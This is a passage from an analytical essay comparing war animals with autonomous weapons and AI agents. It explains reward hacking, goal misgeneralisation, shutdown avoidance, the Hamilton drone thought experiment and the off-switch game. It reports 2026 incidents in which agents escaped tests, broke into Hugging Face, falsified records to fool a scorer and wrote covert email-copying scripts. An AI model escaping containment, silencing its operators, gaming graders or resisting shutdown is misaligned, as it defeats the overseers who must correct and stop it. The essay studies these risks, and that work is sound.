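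By 2016 the story had grown, with OxPol describing Gaak crossing the car park and reaching the M1 motorway. OxPol used the episode to argue that learning machines are unpredictable and therefore dangerous in war. Sharkey did say at the time that Gaak's ability to find its way out "has surprised us all". But a robot that keeps moving and pushes against a flimsy barrier may get out without having learned to seek anything outside. The escape is a reasonable example of a machine surprising its makers, but poor evidence that a learned aim can turn a machine against them.

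### Are such accidents inevitable?

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will cause serious accidents however careful people are. These technologies are complex, so their parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators do not foresee. They are also tightly coupled, so one event sets off the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety measures may add to the danger because they create more ways for parts to interact.

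Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, American management scholars, are more optimistic. They studied what they call high-reliability organisations, which perform well in complex and unpredictable conditions. Hawley lists air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks among their examples. People in these organisations stay wary and try to catch small errors before they grow. Hawley thinks both views have merit. He calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents, but also says that Patriot units fell short of high-reliability standards.

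White's death is the best evidence here for Perrow's argument. Commanders introduced the standby rule to prevent another shootdown, but under it the ordinary order "ready" became an order to fire for any battery in automatic mode. Each rule and setting made sense by itself, but together they let an officer launch a missile without intending to.

The Tang and the South African gun fit his theory less well. Both accidents happened too quickly for people to intervene, but each apparently began with one faulty component rather than a complicated interaction. The gun crews might have lived if the manufacturer had reported the earlier pin failure, if inspectors had found the damaged pins in time, or if an end-stop had held. A disciplined organisation can take measures like these.

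Even the Patriot accidents were partly foreseeable. Hawley had described the dangers of automation 11 years earlier, and the Defense Science Board noted that IFF had often performed poorly in exercises. Hawley says his field can predict the kinds of mistakes people will make with automation, but not when or how often. A supporter of Perrow could reply that the army did not act on the warnings it had, and that discipline is hardest to maintain when nothing has gone wrong for years.

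The Truman's deployment is also a problem for the optimists, who often use carrier flight decks as an example. In May 2025 the ship lost another F/A-18 when a wire meant to stop it on landing failed. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports that the navy blamed a faulty damper and found that poor maintenance, too few staff and insufficient training had contributed. Good habits evidently depend on staffing, practice and time, which a long combat deployment can reduce. Investigators can call almost any accident avoidable afterwards, because they know which warning mattered. Hawley made this objection when a board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the "ready" order.

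An army can instead slow a weapon down so that people have time to correct mistakes, but the weapon may then respond too late to a real attack. After White's death, the US Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units' operations, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They launched no more missiles during the invasion and so shot down no more friendly aircraft. But a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. The order effectively took Patriot out of the fight, according to Hawley, though luckily there were no more ballistic missiles for it to stop.

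## Could training itself lead a machine to act against its makers?

Training can leave a machine with an aim its makers did not intend, even if no enemy interferes and every part works. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out computer tasks on their own) broke into the systems of the company that had trained them, and the company found that training had rewarded some of their cheating. There is no public evidence that a weapon in service has attacked its own side for this reason. The best-known story of a drone doing so describes a test that never took place.

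### Rewarding the wrong thing

Engineers train many machines by reinforcement learning. The machine tries different actions, a program scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The makers of a combat drone may want it to win battles without harming friendly troops, but the program can score only what it can measure, such as targets hit. Rewarding a system in training for something other than what its makers want is called reward misspecification.

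OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known case from about ten years earlier, in which a program learned to play a boat-racing game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, so the program learned to steer the boat in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the system earns its reward in a way nobody intended.

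*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that is rewarded for reducing the sound of gunfire in a conflict zone. It attacks anything loud, including building sites and fireworks. The same reward would also favour attacks on friendly artillery, which may well be the loudest thing in the area. Wiener's war-game machine has the same fault, since it sacrifices the nation to win on points.

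Makers can correct a misspecified reward once they notice it. Anyone who watched the boat could see that something was wrong. A fault is harder to notice if it only occasionally affects the machine's behaviour, or if the makers look at the machine's scores but not at how it earned them.

### Keeping the skill but not the aim

A machine can also learn the wrong aim from a correct reward. In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an aim its makers did not intend. This can happen when two aims would have earned the same score throughout training.

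Langosco and colleagues showed in 2022 that a program can learn a different goal from the one its makers intended. They trained it on a video game, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. The reward was correct, but during training, running to the end had always earned it too. If the coin had been moved around during training, running to the end would not always have earned the reward.

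A weapon could make the same mistake. Suppose an army trains a drone to protect a convoy and rewards it for hitting enemy vehicles. In every exercise, the only vehicles that approach the convoy belong to the enemy. The drone may learn to attack any vehicle that approaches, in which case it will also attack a friendly relief column. It will still fly and aim as well as it did in the exercises, so it could do more damage than a drone that had broken down.

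War makes such mismatches likely. Colijn and Podar point out that uniforms and the fighting environment can change during a conflict, so a system's training data gradually stops matching the conditions it operates in. The remedy is to vary the training and repeat it as conditions change, but the makers have to guess which variations will matter. For example, an army that fears night ambushes may train the system for darkness but fail to anticipate a friendly column arriving from the wrong direction.

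### Why a machine may gain by avoiding shutdown

A machine with a wrong aim is less dangerous if people can switch it off, but a machine may be better able to achieve almost any aim if nobody can switch it off. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this argument in 2008, and Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates it with a robot that fetches coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so staying on helps it succeed, even if it has no fear of death or hostility towards people.

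The same reasoning applies to very different aims. A drone that earns points for destroying radars earns fewer if its operators recall it early, and so does one that earns points for delivering medicine. Both would score higher if the recall order never arrived.

The argument applies only if the machine chooses actions for their later effects and its model of the world includes the fact that people can stop it. The machine must also have some way to prevent them from stopping it, and its score must not already reward stopping on command. A gun that fires at anything matching a radar profile doesn't choose actions for their later effects, so it would not act to avoid shutdown.

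In 2021, Turner and colleagues proved that in certain simplified decision problems, most possible aims favour keeping options open, which usually includes staying on. A drone that earns points only after landing and powering down is an exception. The proof covers all possible aims and assumes that machines choose perfectly, whereas engineers train imperfect systems towards a small number of aims. It explains why the incentive to stay on is common but can't be used to predict how often a trained system will act on it.

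Colijn and Podar go further and claim that autonomous weapons may actively resist shutdown. In their scenario, commanders try to recall a unit whose objective is to "defend at all costs", and it carries on because the recall conflicts with that objective. They cite no real case of this. Designers could avoid this conflict by ranking a stop command above every other objective, but that helps only if the trained part of the system can't get around the ranking.

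### Colonel Hamilton's drone

The most famous example of a machine escaping control in this way comes from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who described it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. Willison (2023) quotes the society's original summary, which presented the story as a simulated test. In that account, a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator made the final decision on each attack. Because training had "reinforced" destroying the sites, the drone treated refusals as interference with its mission and attacked the operator.

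Hamilton said the drone "got its points by killing that threat", according to Business 2 Community. He said it was then trained again, this time losing points for killing the operator. Aviacionline reports that he said the drone began destroying the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

The story spread around the world before the Air Force denied it. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, told The War Zone that the service had not run any such simulation and that Hamilton had described a "hypothetical thought experiment". Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke". Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023) reproduces his correction, in which he says that the thought experiment came from outside the military and that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated". He added that nobody would need to run the experiment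 to see that the outcome was plausible.

The Air Force had a reason to deny an embarrassing test, but no record of such a test has become public, and the man who told the story has withdrawn it. The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved. It still has some force as an argument, which an example with invented numbers makes clearer.

Suppose the drone finds ten missile sites and earns 10 points for each one it destroys. The operator vetoes four of the attacks. If the drone obeys, it destroys six sites and earns 60 points. Without the vetoes, it would destroy all ten and earn 100, so escaping them could gain it up to 40 points. Now suppose the trainers deduct 200 points for harming the operator.

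| What the drone does | Points without the penalty | Points with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the vetoes | 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator and attacks all ten sites | 100 | −100 |
| Destroys the tower and attacks all ten sites | 100 | 100 |

The penalty makes killing the operator a bad choice, but the drone still gains 40 points if it silences the operator some other way. If the trainers also penalise attacks on the tower, the drone could fly behind a hill where the radio doesn't reach, or attack before the operator has time to answer. Each penalty rules out only one method, so the trainers have to think of every method in advance.

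Changing what earns points works better than adding penalties. If a strike earns points only after the operator has approved it, a drone without an operator earns nothing, so it does better by protecting the tower. But it would also gain by making doubtful targets look certain in its reports, because that would win more approvals. The trainers could instead give the drone 10 points for every veto it obeys, so that it earns 100 points whether the operator approves or vetoes its strikes. If attacks use fuel or put the drone at risk, however, it would then do best by finding targets that the operator is sure to refuse. Soares and colleagues analysed similar rewards in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*, and found none that fully solved the problem.

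The story also leaves out how the drone would discover that killing the operator helps. It could learn this by trial and error only if its simulator included an operator whom it could hit and whose death ended the vetoes. Few engineers would have a reason to build such a simulator, and any who built it would see the result on a screen long before a real drone flew. A drone that could plan using broad knowledge of the world would not need trial and error, because it could work out that an operator without a communications tower can't send a veto. Hamilton's scenario is therefore much more plausible for a capable planning system than for the simple trained components that engineers could fit to a drone in 2023.

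### The off-switch game

A drone with a scoring system like Hamilton's treats a veto only as lost points, but a machine could instead treat it as information about what its makers want. *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell first released in 2016, explores this idea through a game with one robot and one person. The robot aims only to do what is valuable to the person. The person knows the value of the action the robot is considering, but the robot does not. The paper calls this value U.

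The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, a rational person lets it act when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. The result is U or 0, whichever is larger, so deferring is worth E[max(U,0)].

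Deferring can never be worse than the other choices. For every possible value of U, max(U,0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average must therefore be at least as large as E[U] and at least as large as 0, or in symbols:

E[max(U,0)] ≥ max(E[U],0)

Suppose a drone finds a radar that has a 0.8 probability of being the enemy's and a 0.2 probability of being friendly. Destroying an enemy radar is worth +10, and destroying a friendly one is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Deferring to its operator is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the operator stops the attack if the radar is friendly. A drone that disabled its off-switch would lose 4 points on average, so it has a reason to keep the switch working.

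This gain depends on the drone's uncertainty. If the drone is certain that the radar is hostile, it calculates that acting and deferring are both worth 10, and even a small penalty for waiting makes it better to act at once. A trained model that is completely confident in a wrong answer will likewise calculate no benefit from asking, even though its makers most need it to ask in that situation.

Human error can also remove the gain from deferring. Suppose the operator decides wrongly with probability e, whether the radar is hostile or friendly. Deferring is then worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e, or 8 − 12e. If the operator is wrong one time in ten, deferring is worth 6.8 and is still the better choice. If the operator is wrong one time in three, deferring is worth 4, the same as acting at once. At higher error rates, the drone does better to ignore the operator.

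The higher the probability the drone assigns to the radar being hostile, the more accurate the operator must be to make deferring worthwhile. If that probability rises to 0.98, acting at once is worth 9.4, and deferring is better only if the operator is wrong less than about 4% of the time. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide and a poor picture of the air traffic. Operators in that position might easily be wrong more often than that, so better recognition software could make a machine of this kind less likely to defer to them.

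The game also assumes that the designers have described the robot's uncertainty correctly. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a robot with a mistaken model of what people might want can ignore its off-switch even in games like this. Engineers have no established way to make a large trained system uncertain about its makers' wishes in the way the game requires. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a score that the trainers specify in advance, as in the Hamilton story, and nothing in that score makes the system treat a veto as evidence of what its makers want.

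### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

Until recently, most evidence about these failures came from games and small experiments. A much larger case was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, by agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could break into software. It ran them in an isolated environment, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July and then into OpenAI's own research systems, where they gained full administrator access to one cluster of computers. OpenAI noticed on 19 July and began stopping the tests.

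Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. These were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. But more than 90% of a group of 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours quickly joined in, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

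The investigators concluded that most of the attacking agents targeted Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to find answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve properly and had already found a shortcut to the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not help them.

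OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident, though it also describes the agents' reasoning about the scorer. METR's reading better explains why agents that already had the answers kept going. That reading has limits, because OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators also relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. However, they took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, and they published several findings embarrassing to the company.

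The likely causes in training match both of the failures described above. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. According to the company's technical report, such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the attack. This is reward misspecification, since the score measured whether the copy matched and not whether the agent had done the work. OpenAI also believes that the secret communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together, which resembles goal misgeneralisation. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so both explanations rest on OpenAI's account.

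The agents behaved differently from Hamilton's drone in some respects. Some risked ruining their own scores to gather information for the others, and several crashed or ended their own runs as a result. A simple points-maximiser would not do that, and neither would a machine that put its own survival first. But the agents did treat oversight as an obstacle. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified records of the agents' actions. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents did this to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

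Russell described the incident as a significant loss of control, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The loss was temporary, because OpenAI could still stop the tests once it understood what was happening. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the control loop failed at sensing, since for about a week the company did not know there was anything to stop.

OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an outlier that needed an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very long working times and messages between agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In early experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that agents were more than a hundred times less likely to break into other systems when they ran with the instructions and software used in its public products.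 These results suggest that the setting matters a great deal, but they are less reassuring about war, where soldiers often face impossible tasks and long missions.

### Other incidents and the shelved model

Other evidence suggests that the July attack was not a freak event. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents did things their users did not want, escaped from tests or made up results. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a page OpenAI maintains listed 19 incidents by mid-October. In one of them, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website that had initially blocked it. In its written reasoning, the agent questioned several times whether this was ethical. An automated grader then marked some of its responses correct, so the training process may have rewarded the conduct.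 The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had warned in September that a scoring program that misses cheating "pays out anyway" and makes cheating more likely next time.

Training against one fault may also produce another. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times, the company said the behaviour might stem from training models to resist malicious instructions, but it was not certain. If that explanation is right, the case resembles the second half of Hamilton's story, in which a correction led to new misconduct.

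Some incidents don't show a wrong aim. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet by mistake during security tests. In one, a model attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and deleted records. This is closer to the Patriot shootdowns than to the Hamilton story, because the model had orders to attack and picked the wrong victim.

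Counts of reported incidents can't show how often incidents actually happen, because they depend on how hard people look. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 reported incidents a day in the month to 7 August, its highest figure so far, but public attention to the subject was also high. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits during an internal investigation. OpenAI rejects the accusations as presented and says the whole industry faces similar risks. No court has yet tested the claim.

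OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Without published test results, outsiders can't tell how often or how seriously it misbehaved. Still, OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic and would have had little reason to withhold its best model over a trivial fault.

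On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The company had recently resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. Working offline limits the damage a model can do during training, but does not by itself change what the model learns.

In 2025 Palisade Research, an American research group, tested directly whether trained systems would avoid shutdown. It gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would soon shut them down. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes disabled the script so that it could finish, including in a few runs where it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the instructions were ambiguous, since the model was also instructed to complete the problems, and found that the behaviour disappeared when the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority. The experiments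 show that a system can work around a shutdown to finish a task, but not that it values staying on for its own sake. An operator whose drone did not return when recalled would face much the same problem in either case.

### Whether this applies to weapons

A sceptic can fairly object that all of these cases involve language models or agents built on them, which are very different from a weapon. OpenAI's agents could write software, draw on wide knowledge and work for days. The trained part of an attack drone is usually much narrower. It may mark anything in the camera's picture that looks like a tank, while ordinary code steers the drone towards the mark. A model like that has no plan and no information about its operator, and the points it earned in training play no part in how it works afterwards. It doesn't choose actions, so it can't gain by destroying a radio tower.

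For weapons of this kind, the objection is largely right. They can fire on friendly vehicles because their trained models learned the wrong pattern, and testers can miss the fault. This danger is serious, but it is one of mistaken identity, and removing the operator would not improve the model's results. It is less certain that most weapons in service are of this kind, because armies disclose little about their software. Outsiders have to infer it from wreckage, makers' claims and the limited computing power a cheap drone can carry.

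The objection does not depend on machines remaining less intelligent than people. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control through AI behaviour "far below the level of superintelligence". For example, OpenAI's agents took over part of the company's computer systems even though they misunderstood the scorer and got in one another's way.

Narrowness would no longer be a safeguard if a weapon's makers trained it to pursue results over a whole mission and let it choose the means. A drone trained with a reward for each missile site it destroyed, and free to choose its own route, radio settings and order of attack, would meet most of the conditions for Hamilton's scenario. So would a general-purpose model that directed many simple drones. Each drone might only be able to recognise tanks, but the system directing them could plan, and its model of the world could include the people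 who might stop it. In its targeting doctrine, the US military already anticipates AI that initiates actions while people monitor it.

These failures could also enter a narrow weapon through the people and programs that build it. Developers increasingly use AI agents to write software and grade tests. According to Forlini, a model that OpenAI used as an automated grader tried on 6 October 2026 to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation. If an army relied on a grader like that to test target recognition, a sentry robot that fired on friendly uniforms could pass and go into service.

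## How far does the Doberman comparison hold for machines?

The popular argument extends its claims about dogs to armed machines. Machines are most like dogs in how they fail when a situation differs from their training. The comparison is weakest on obedience, because a captor can give a robot new orders far more easily than he can win over a dog.

### How the behaviour forms

A dog comes to its trainer with inherited inclinations. It feels hunger and fear, it forms attachments, and its ancestors lived with people who tended not to keep dogs that bit them. The trainer strengthens some of these inclinations and restrains others. A model starts from random numbers, as Feldman and colleagues point out, and nothing in those numbers inclines it to spare its own side. Any substitute for loyalty must come from its training or from rules that engineers build into the system around it.

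Rebecca Crootof (2018) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* that when armies teach soldiers the law of war, they assume the soldiers already have common sense and a basic morality from growing up in a society. She writes that autonomous weapons are "only as sensible, flexible, and moral as their training data and code".

But a machine can rehearse far more than a dog can. Soviet trainers could not have their dogs practise with live charges, whereas a model can go through millions of simulated battles and learn from its failures. This helps only if the simulation resembles the real battle. So although a machine starts out more dangerous than a dog, its makers have more opportunity to correct it before they deploy it.

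### Fear, pain and other motives

Pain and terror drove war elephants to trample their own troops. Nothing suggests that weapons now in service feel either, so noise and damage won't make them panic, and they won't resent a harsh trainer. In this respect they are safer than animals. But they also lack the feelings that hold an animal back. A dog fond of its handler has a reason not to bite him, and a frightened dog may refuse to attack at all.

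People readily imagine motives in a machine that looks like an animal. Many people were horrified in 2021 when the American company Ghost Robotics fitted a sniper rifle to a four-legged robot. The Conversation explains that a remote operator fully controlled the robot, but people saw a gun making its own decisions because dogs make their own. Comparing a robot to a Doberman can therefore make it seem more autonomous than it is.

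A machine can still be dangerous without fear or anger, since staying switched on helps it achieve almost any aim. In TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"*, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, predicts that any smart AI agent will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. The experiments so far are too few and too ambiguous to show that this is true of every such agent.

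The computer scientist Ben Goertzel described the agents that escaped from their tests in July 2026 as amoral rather than evil. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) quotes him as saying that they didn't know they were cheating and were only trying to complete their goals. But many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had recognised that the attack was outside their task.

### What people can see inside

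Engineers can examine a machine in ways they can't examine a dog. They can record what its sensors received, replay its failures and run thousands of tests on an identical copy. But they can't tell why a trained model made a choice just by looking at the numbers inside it.

A dog's handler can't see inside its mind, but he can often read its posture, and a growl may warn him of a bite. A model that is about to mistake a friendly tank for an enemy one gives no such warning and may assign high confidence to the wrong answer. Feldman and colleagues want operators to watch displays of the activity inside a model's layers so they can notice when it is having trouble. They did not test whether an operator could spot a wrong target in time.

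Hinton expects the inner workings of AI systems to become even harder to understand. *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (Magdaleno, 2026) reports that he also warned of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests. A system that could detect when people were testing it might behave well only during the tests. That would remove much of the advantage of being able to test a machine thousands of times. For now, a machine is safer than a dog from an investigator's point of view, but more dangerous for a soldier standing next to it who can judge it only by its outward behaviour.

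### Unfamiliar conditions

The comparison is strongest when a machine meets something it wasn't trained for. The Soviet dogs had trained with quiet, stationary tanks, and the elephants at Megara had not trained with burning pigs. Feldman and colleagues argue that a good model can cope with new examples of familiar things but will probably fail with something outside its training. For instance, a model that classifies clear photographs accurately will struggle with blurred, dark or cluttered ones.

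A dog and a machine may fail in quite different ways, however. An animal in a situation it can't handle often refuses to go on, panics or runs to a place it knows. A recognition model may go on picking targets at its normal speed unless its designers have added a way to detect unfamiliar conditions. A dog also has abilities that nobody taught it for the job, such as recognising its handler by smell when he changes his uniform. A model that has learned to recognise summer camouflage may have nothing else to go by. The machine is therefore probably more dangerous than the dog in unfamiliar conditions.

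An analogy can also suggest failures that may never happen. Feldman and colleagues compare elephants that have lost their drivers with a drone swarm that has lost communication, and suggest that the drones might attack one another. They cite no swarm that has done this. The elephants lashed out because they were hurt and trapped, but drones that lose contact will do whatever their software specifies, which could simply be to land.

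### One dog or thousands of copies

A badly trained dog endangers the people near it, but other dogs don't inherit its training faults. An army may put the same model into thousands of drones. Feldman and colleagues warn that an enemy could then defeat them all by finding a single way to fool the model.

Suppose an army has 1,000 guard dogs, and each has a 1% chance of bolting when it hears an unfamiliar siren. If each dog reacts independently, about ten will bolt, and more than 30 almost never will. Now suppose the army has 1,000 identical drones, and a new marking on its vehicles has a 1% chance of triggering a shared flaw that makes the drones attack them. There is a 99% chance that nothing happens and a 1% chance that all 1,000 attack. The average number of failures is ten in both cases, but the army could cope with ten runaway dogs far more easily than with 1,000 attacking drones. Real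 drones would fail less uniformly, because they would see the marking from different angles or not at all.

Copying also makes flaws easier to fix. Once engineers have corrected the model, they can send the new version to every drone, whereas a trainer has to correct each dog separately. Feldman and colleagues suggest giving operators several models with different designs or training data, so that no single trick works against all of them, but this would give the army more models to test.

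Hinton has claimed that digital copies instantly share what they learn, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever one of them had learned. But according to a critique on the Korean news site OhmyNews, today's large language models don't learn while people are using them. Their makers train them, mostly before releasing a new version. If a drone's model is fixed in the same way, a bad lesson can't spread through the fleet during a battle, although a bad update can. Machines that share a flaw are more dangerous than dogs until someone finds it, but they are easier to correct afterwards.

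### Hinton's tiger cub

Hinton prefers to compare AI to a tiger cub. In CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, he says that anyone who keeps one should worry unless they are very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. Unlike the Doberman argument, which is about faulty training in an animal whose strength people know, this argument is about growing power. A cub can do little harm because it is small, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave later. Similarly, an AI system might be safe only as long as people can outwit or overpower it.

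In Shanghai in July 2025, Hinton said that the owner of a tiger can either train it not to attack or get rid of it. Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* reports that he ruled out getting rid of AI. According to Magdaleno, he explained in October 2026 that AI offers too many benefits. He now wants developers to model AI on a mother, who looks after her baby even though she is far more capable than it is. Such a system would not want to remove its caring instinct even if it could rewrite its own code.

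He has admitted that the technical details are unclear. The idea also fits weapons badly, because an instinct to care for people in general would conflict with a weapon's job of attacking some of them. An instinct to protect only one side would make the weapon more like a guard dog than a mother.

Unlike a tiger, which grows whether or not its owner wants it to, a drone's model normally stays the same until someone replaces it. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports a speech in which Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, cited a podcaster's remark that large language models "don't get better over time the way a human would". Sutton regards the lack of continual learning as a serious bottleneck.

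His point weakens the tiger comparison for a single drone but not for an army's whole arsenal. Developers keep releasing more capable models, and an army that fears its rivals has a reason to adopt them. Machines are more dangerous than Dobermans in this respect, because a Doberman stops growing. But an army can test each new version before using it, which a tiger's owner can never do.

Hinton estimates, from personal judgement rather than calculation, that there is a 10% to 20% risk that AI will eventually take control from humans. In August 2026 he said that nobody "really has a clue" what AI will be like in ten years.

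### Why a captor can use a robot more easily than a dog

In February 2014 the Taliban revealed that they had captured a British military dog. Crootof notes that their spokesman said it was unhurt and that nobody was mistreating it. The dog was useful to them as propaganda. To use it against British soldiers, they would have had to win its trust, teach it new commands and overcome its habit of treating those soldiers as friends.

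A dog's attachment to its handler is part of the dog. It can change, since armies assign dogs to new handlers, and a patient captor might also win a dog's attachment. But he would have to work with each dog separately and could never be sure of the result.

A robot follows an army's orders because of its software and the credentials it accepts. It has no attachment for a captor to overcome, so someone who can change the software or credentials can command it, as the Russians who repair captured Vampires do. Crootof treats this as a basic difference between autonomous weapons and living fighters. People can coerce or trick an animal, but it keeps some independence, whereas an autonomous weapon's owners, or a hacker who breaks into it, can switch it to direct human control.

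Making a robot more obedient therefore carries a risk that seldom arises with a dog. Perfect obedience to its handler makes a dog safer for him without making it more useful to his enemies. A robot that follows every authorised order exactly is less likely to pursue a wrong aim, but it is also a better weapon for anyone who obtains the credentials to command it.

Designers could try to imitate a dog's attachment by building a robot that will not fire on its own side, whoever gives the order. This might stop an enemy who had stolen an operator's password, but not a captor with time to replace the software, and it would work only if the robot could recognise its own side. It would also stop the robot from carrying out legitimate orders in an emergency, such as an order to destroy a friendly vehicle that the enemy had captured.

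Being able to transfer control easily also helps the robot's owners. At the Hydaspes, after archers shot the elephants' drivers, nobody could take charge of the animals. If a drone's operator is killed, a colleague with the right credentials can take over, perhaps within seconds.

Animals remain a good comparison for some kinds of enemy interference. The agents who drugged Mahmud's elephants made them dangerous to their own camp without winning their loyalty. Feldman and colleagues compare this to a "zero-day exploit", an attack on a weakness that the defender doesn't yet know about. They add that if an enemy made a weapon strike its own operators even once, the army would have to withdraw every weapon of that type for inspection. An army whose elephants drank poisoned water would not have the same reason to distrust every elephant.

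### Dolphin trainers and elephant drivers

Heather Roff, an American researcher who has advised governments on autonomous weapons, thinks comparing a machine to the right animal can clarify how people keep control of it. In Duck of Minerva's *Analogies in War* (2016), she chooses the US Navy's dolphins and sea lions. The navy uses these unarmed animals mainly to find mines and recover objects, and occasionally to intercept divers. Unlike most military dogs, they work out of their trainer's sight and adapt to changes on their own, which is what supporters of autonomous weapons want from a machine.

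Roff argues that the animal is part of a team with its trainer rather than a tool. The trainer makes sure the animal has the right training, certification and assignments, while other authorities train and supervise the trainer. If something goes wrong, the fault may lie anywhere in this system. She draws on *Florida v. Harris*, in which the US Supreme Court accepted certification and continued training as evidence that a police dog trained to find drugs is reliable.

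From this she concludes that an army can't test a learning weapon once and then store it like a shell, but has to train it regularly in realistic conditions. She calls such weapons "closer to the dolphin than they are to the landmine" and wants limits on where and for how long they operate.

Her strongest point is the need for repeated testing, especially of weapons whose software changes. The idea of a team is less convincing. A dolphin and its trainer get to know each other over years, but a drone may have a new operator every day, and an update can change its behaviour overnight. The navy's experience is also with unarmed animals, and a weapon that goes after the wrong object may kill someone, where a sea lion would only waste time.

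Feldman and colleagues model their proposal on the mahout, or elephant driver. They write that King Pyrrhus had mahouts steer the elephants while soldiers fought from towers on the animals' backs. They propose that "AI operators" similarly monitor how the models in weapons behave and switch to different ones when necessary, so that soldiers can concentrate on the fight.

A mahout sat on his elephant, but jamming can cut a drone off from its human operator. Feldman and colleagues would therefore add a second AI system near the battlefield, which would learn by watching the human operators and take their place when the link failed. This "mechanical mahout" is the weakest part of the plan, because it is also a trained system and could fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the weapon. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that such models can drift from their task and propose backup software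 with fixed rules. The plan divides the work usefully, but when the link fails, it relies on engineering rather than on anything like the bond between an elephant and its driver.

### The case against analogies

Crootof thinks animals may be the best analogy for autonomous weapons, but she rejects even that as a basis for law. Lawyers who treat an autonomous weapon as an ordinary weapon ask whether an army can use it lawfully, and it may be able to. If they treat it as a soldier, they ask whether it can tell a combatant from a civilian by itself, and in 2018 Crootof thought it couldn't. The choice of analogy therefore settles the legal question in advance. She says supporters and opponents of a ban both switch between the two analogies as it suits them, and admits she has done so herself.

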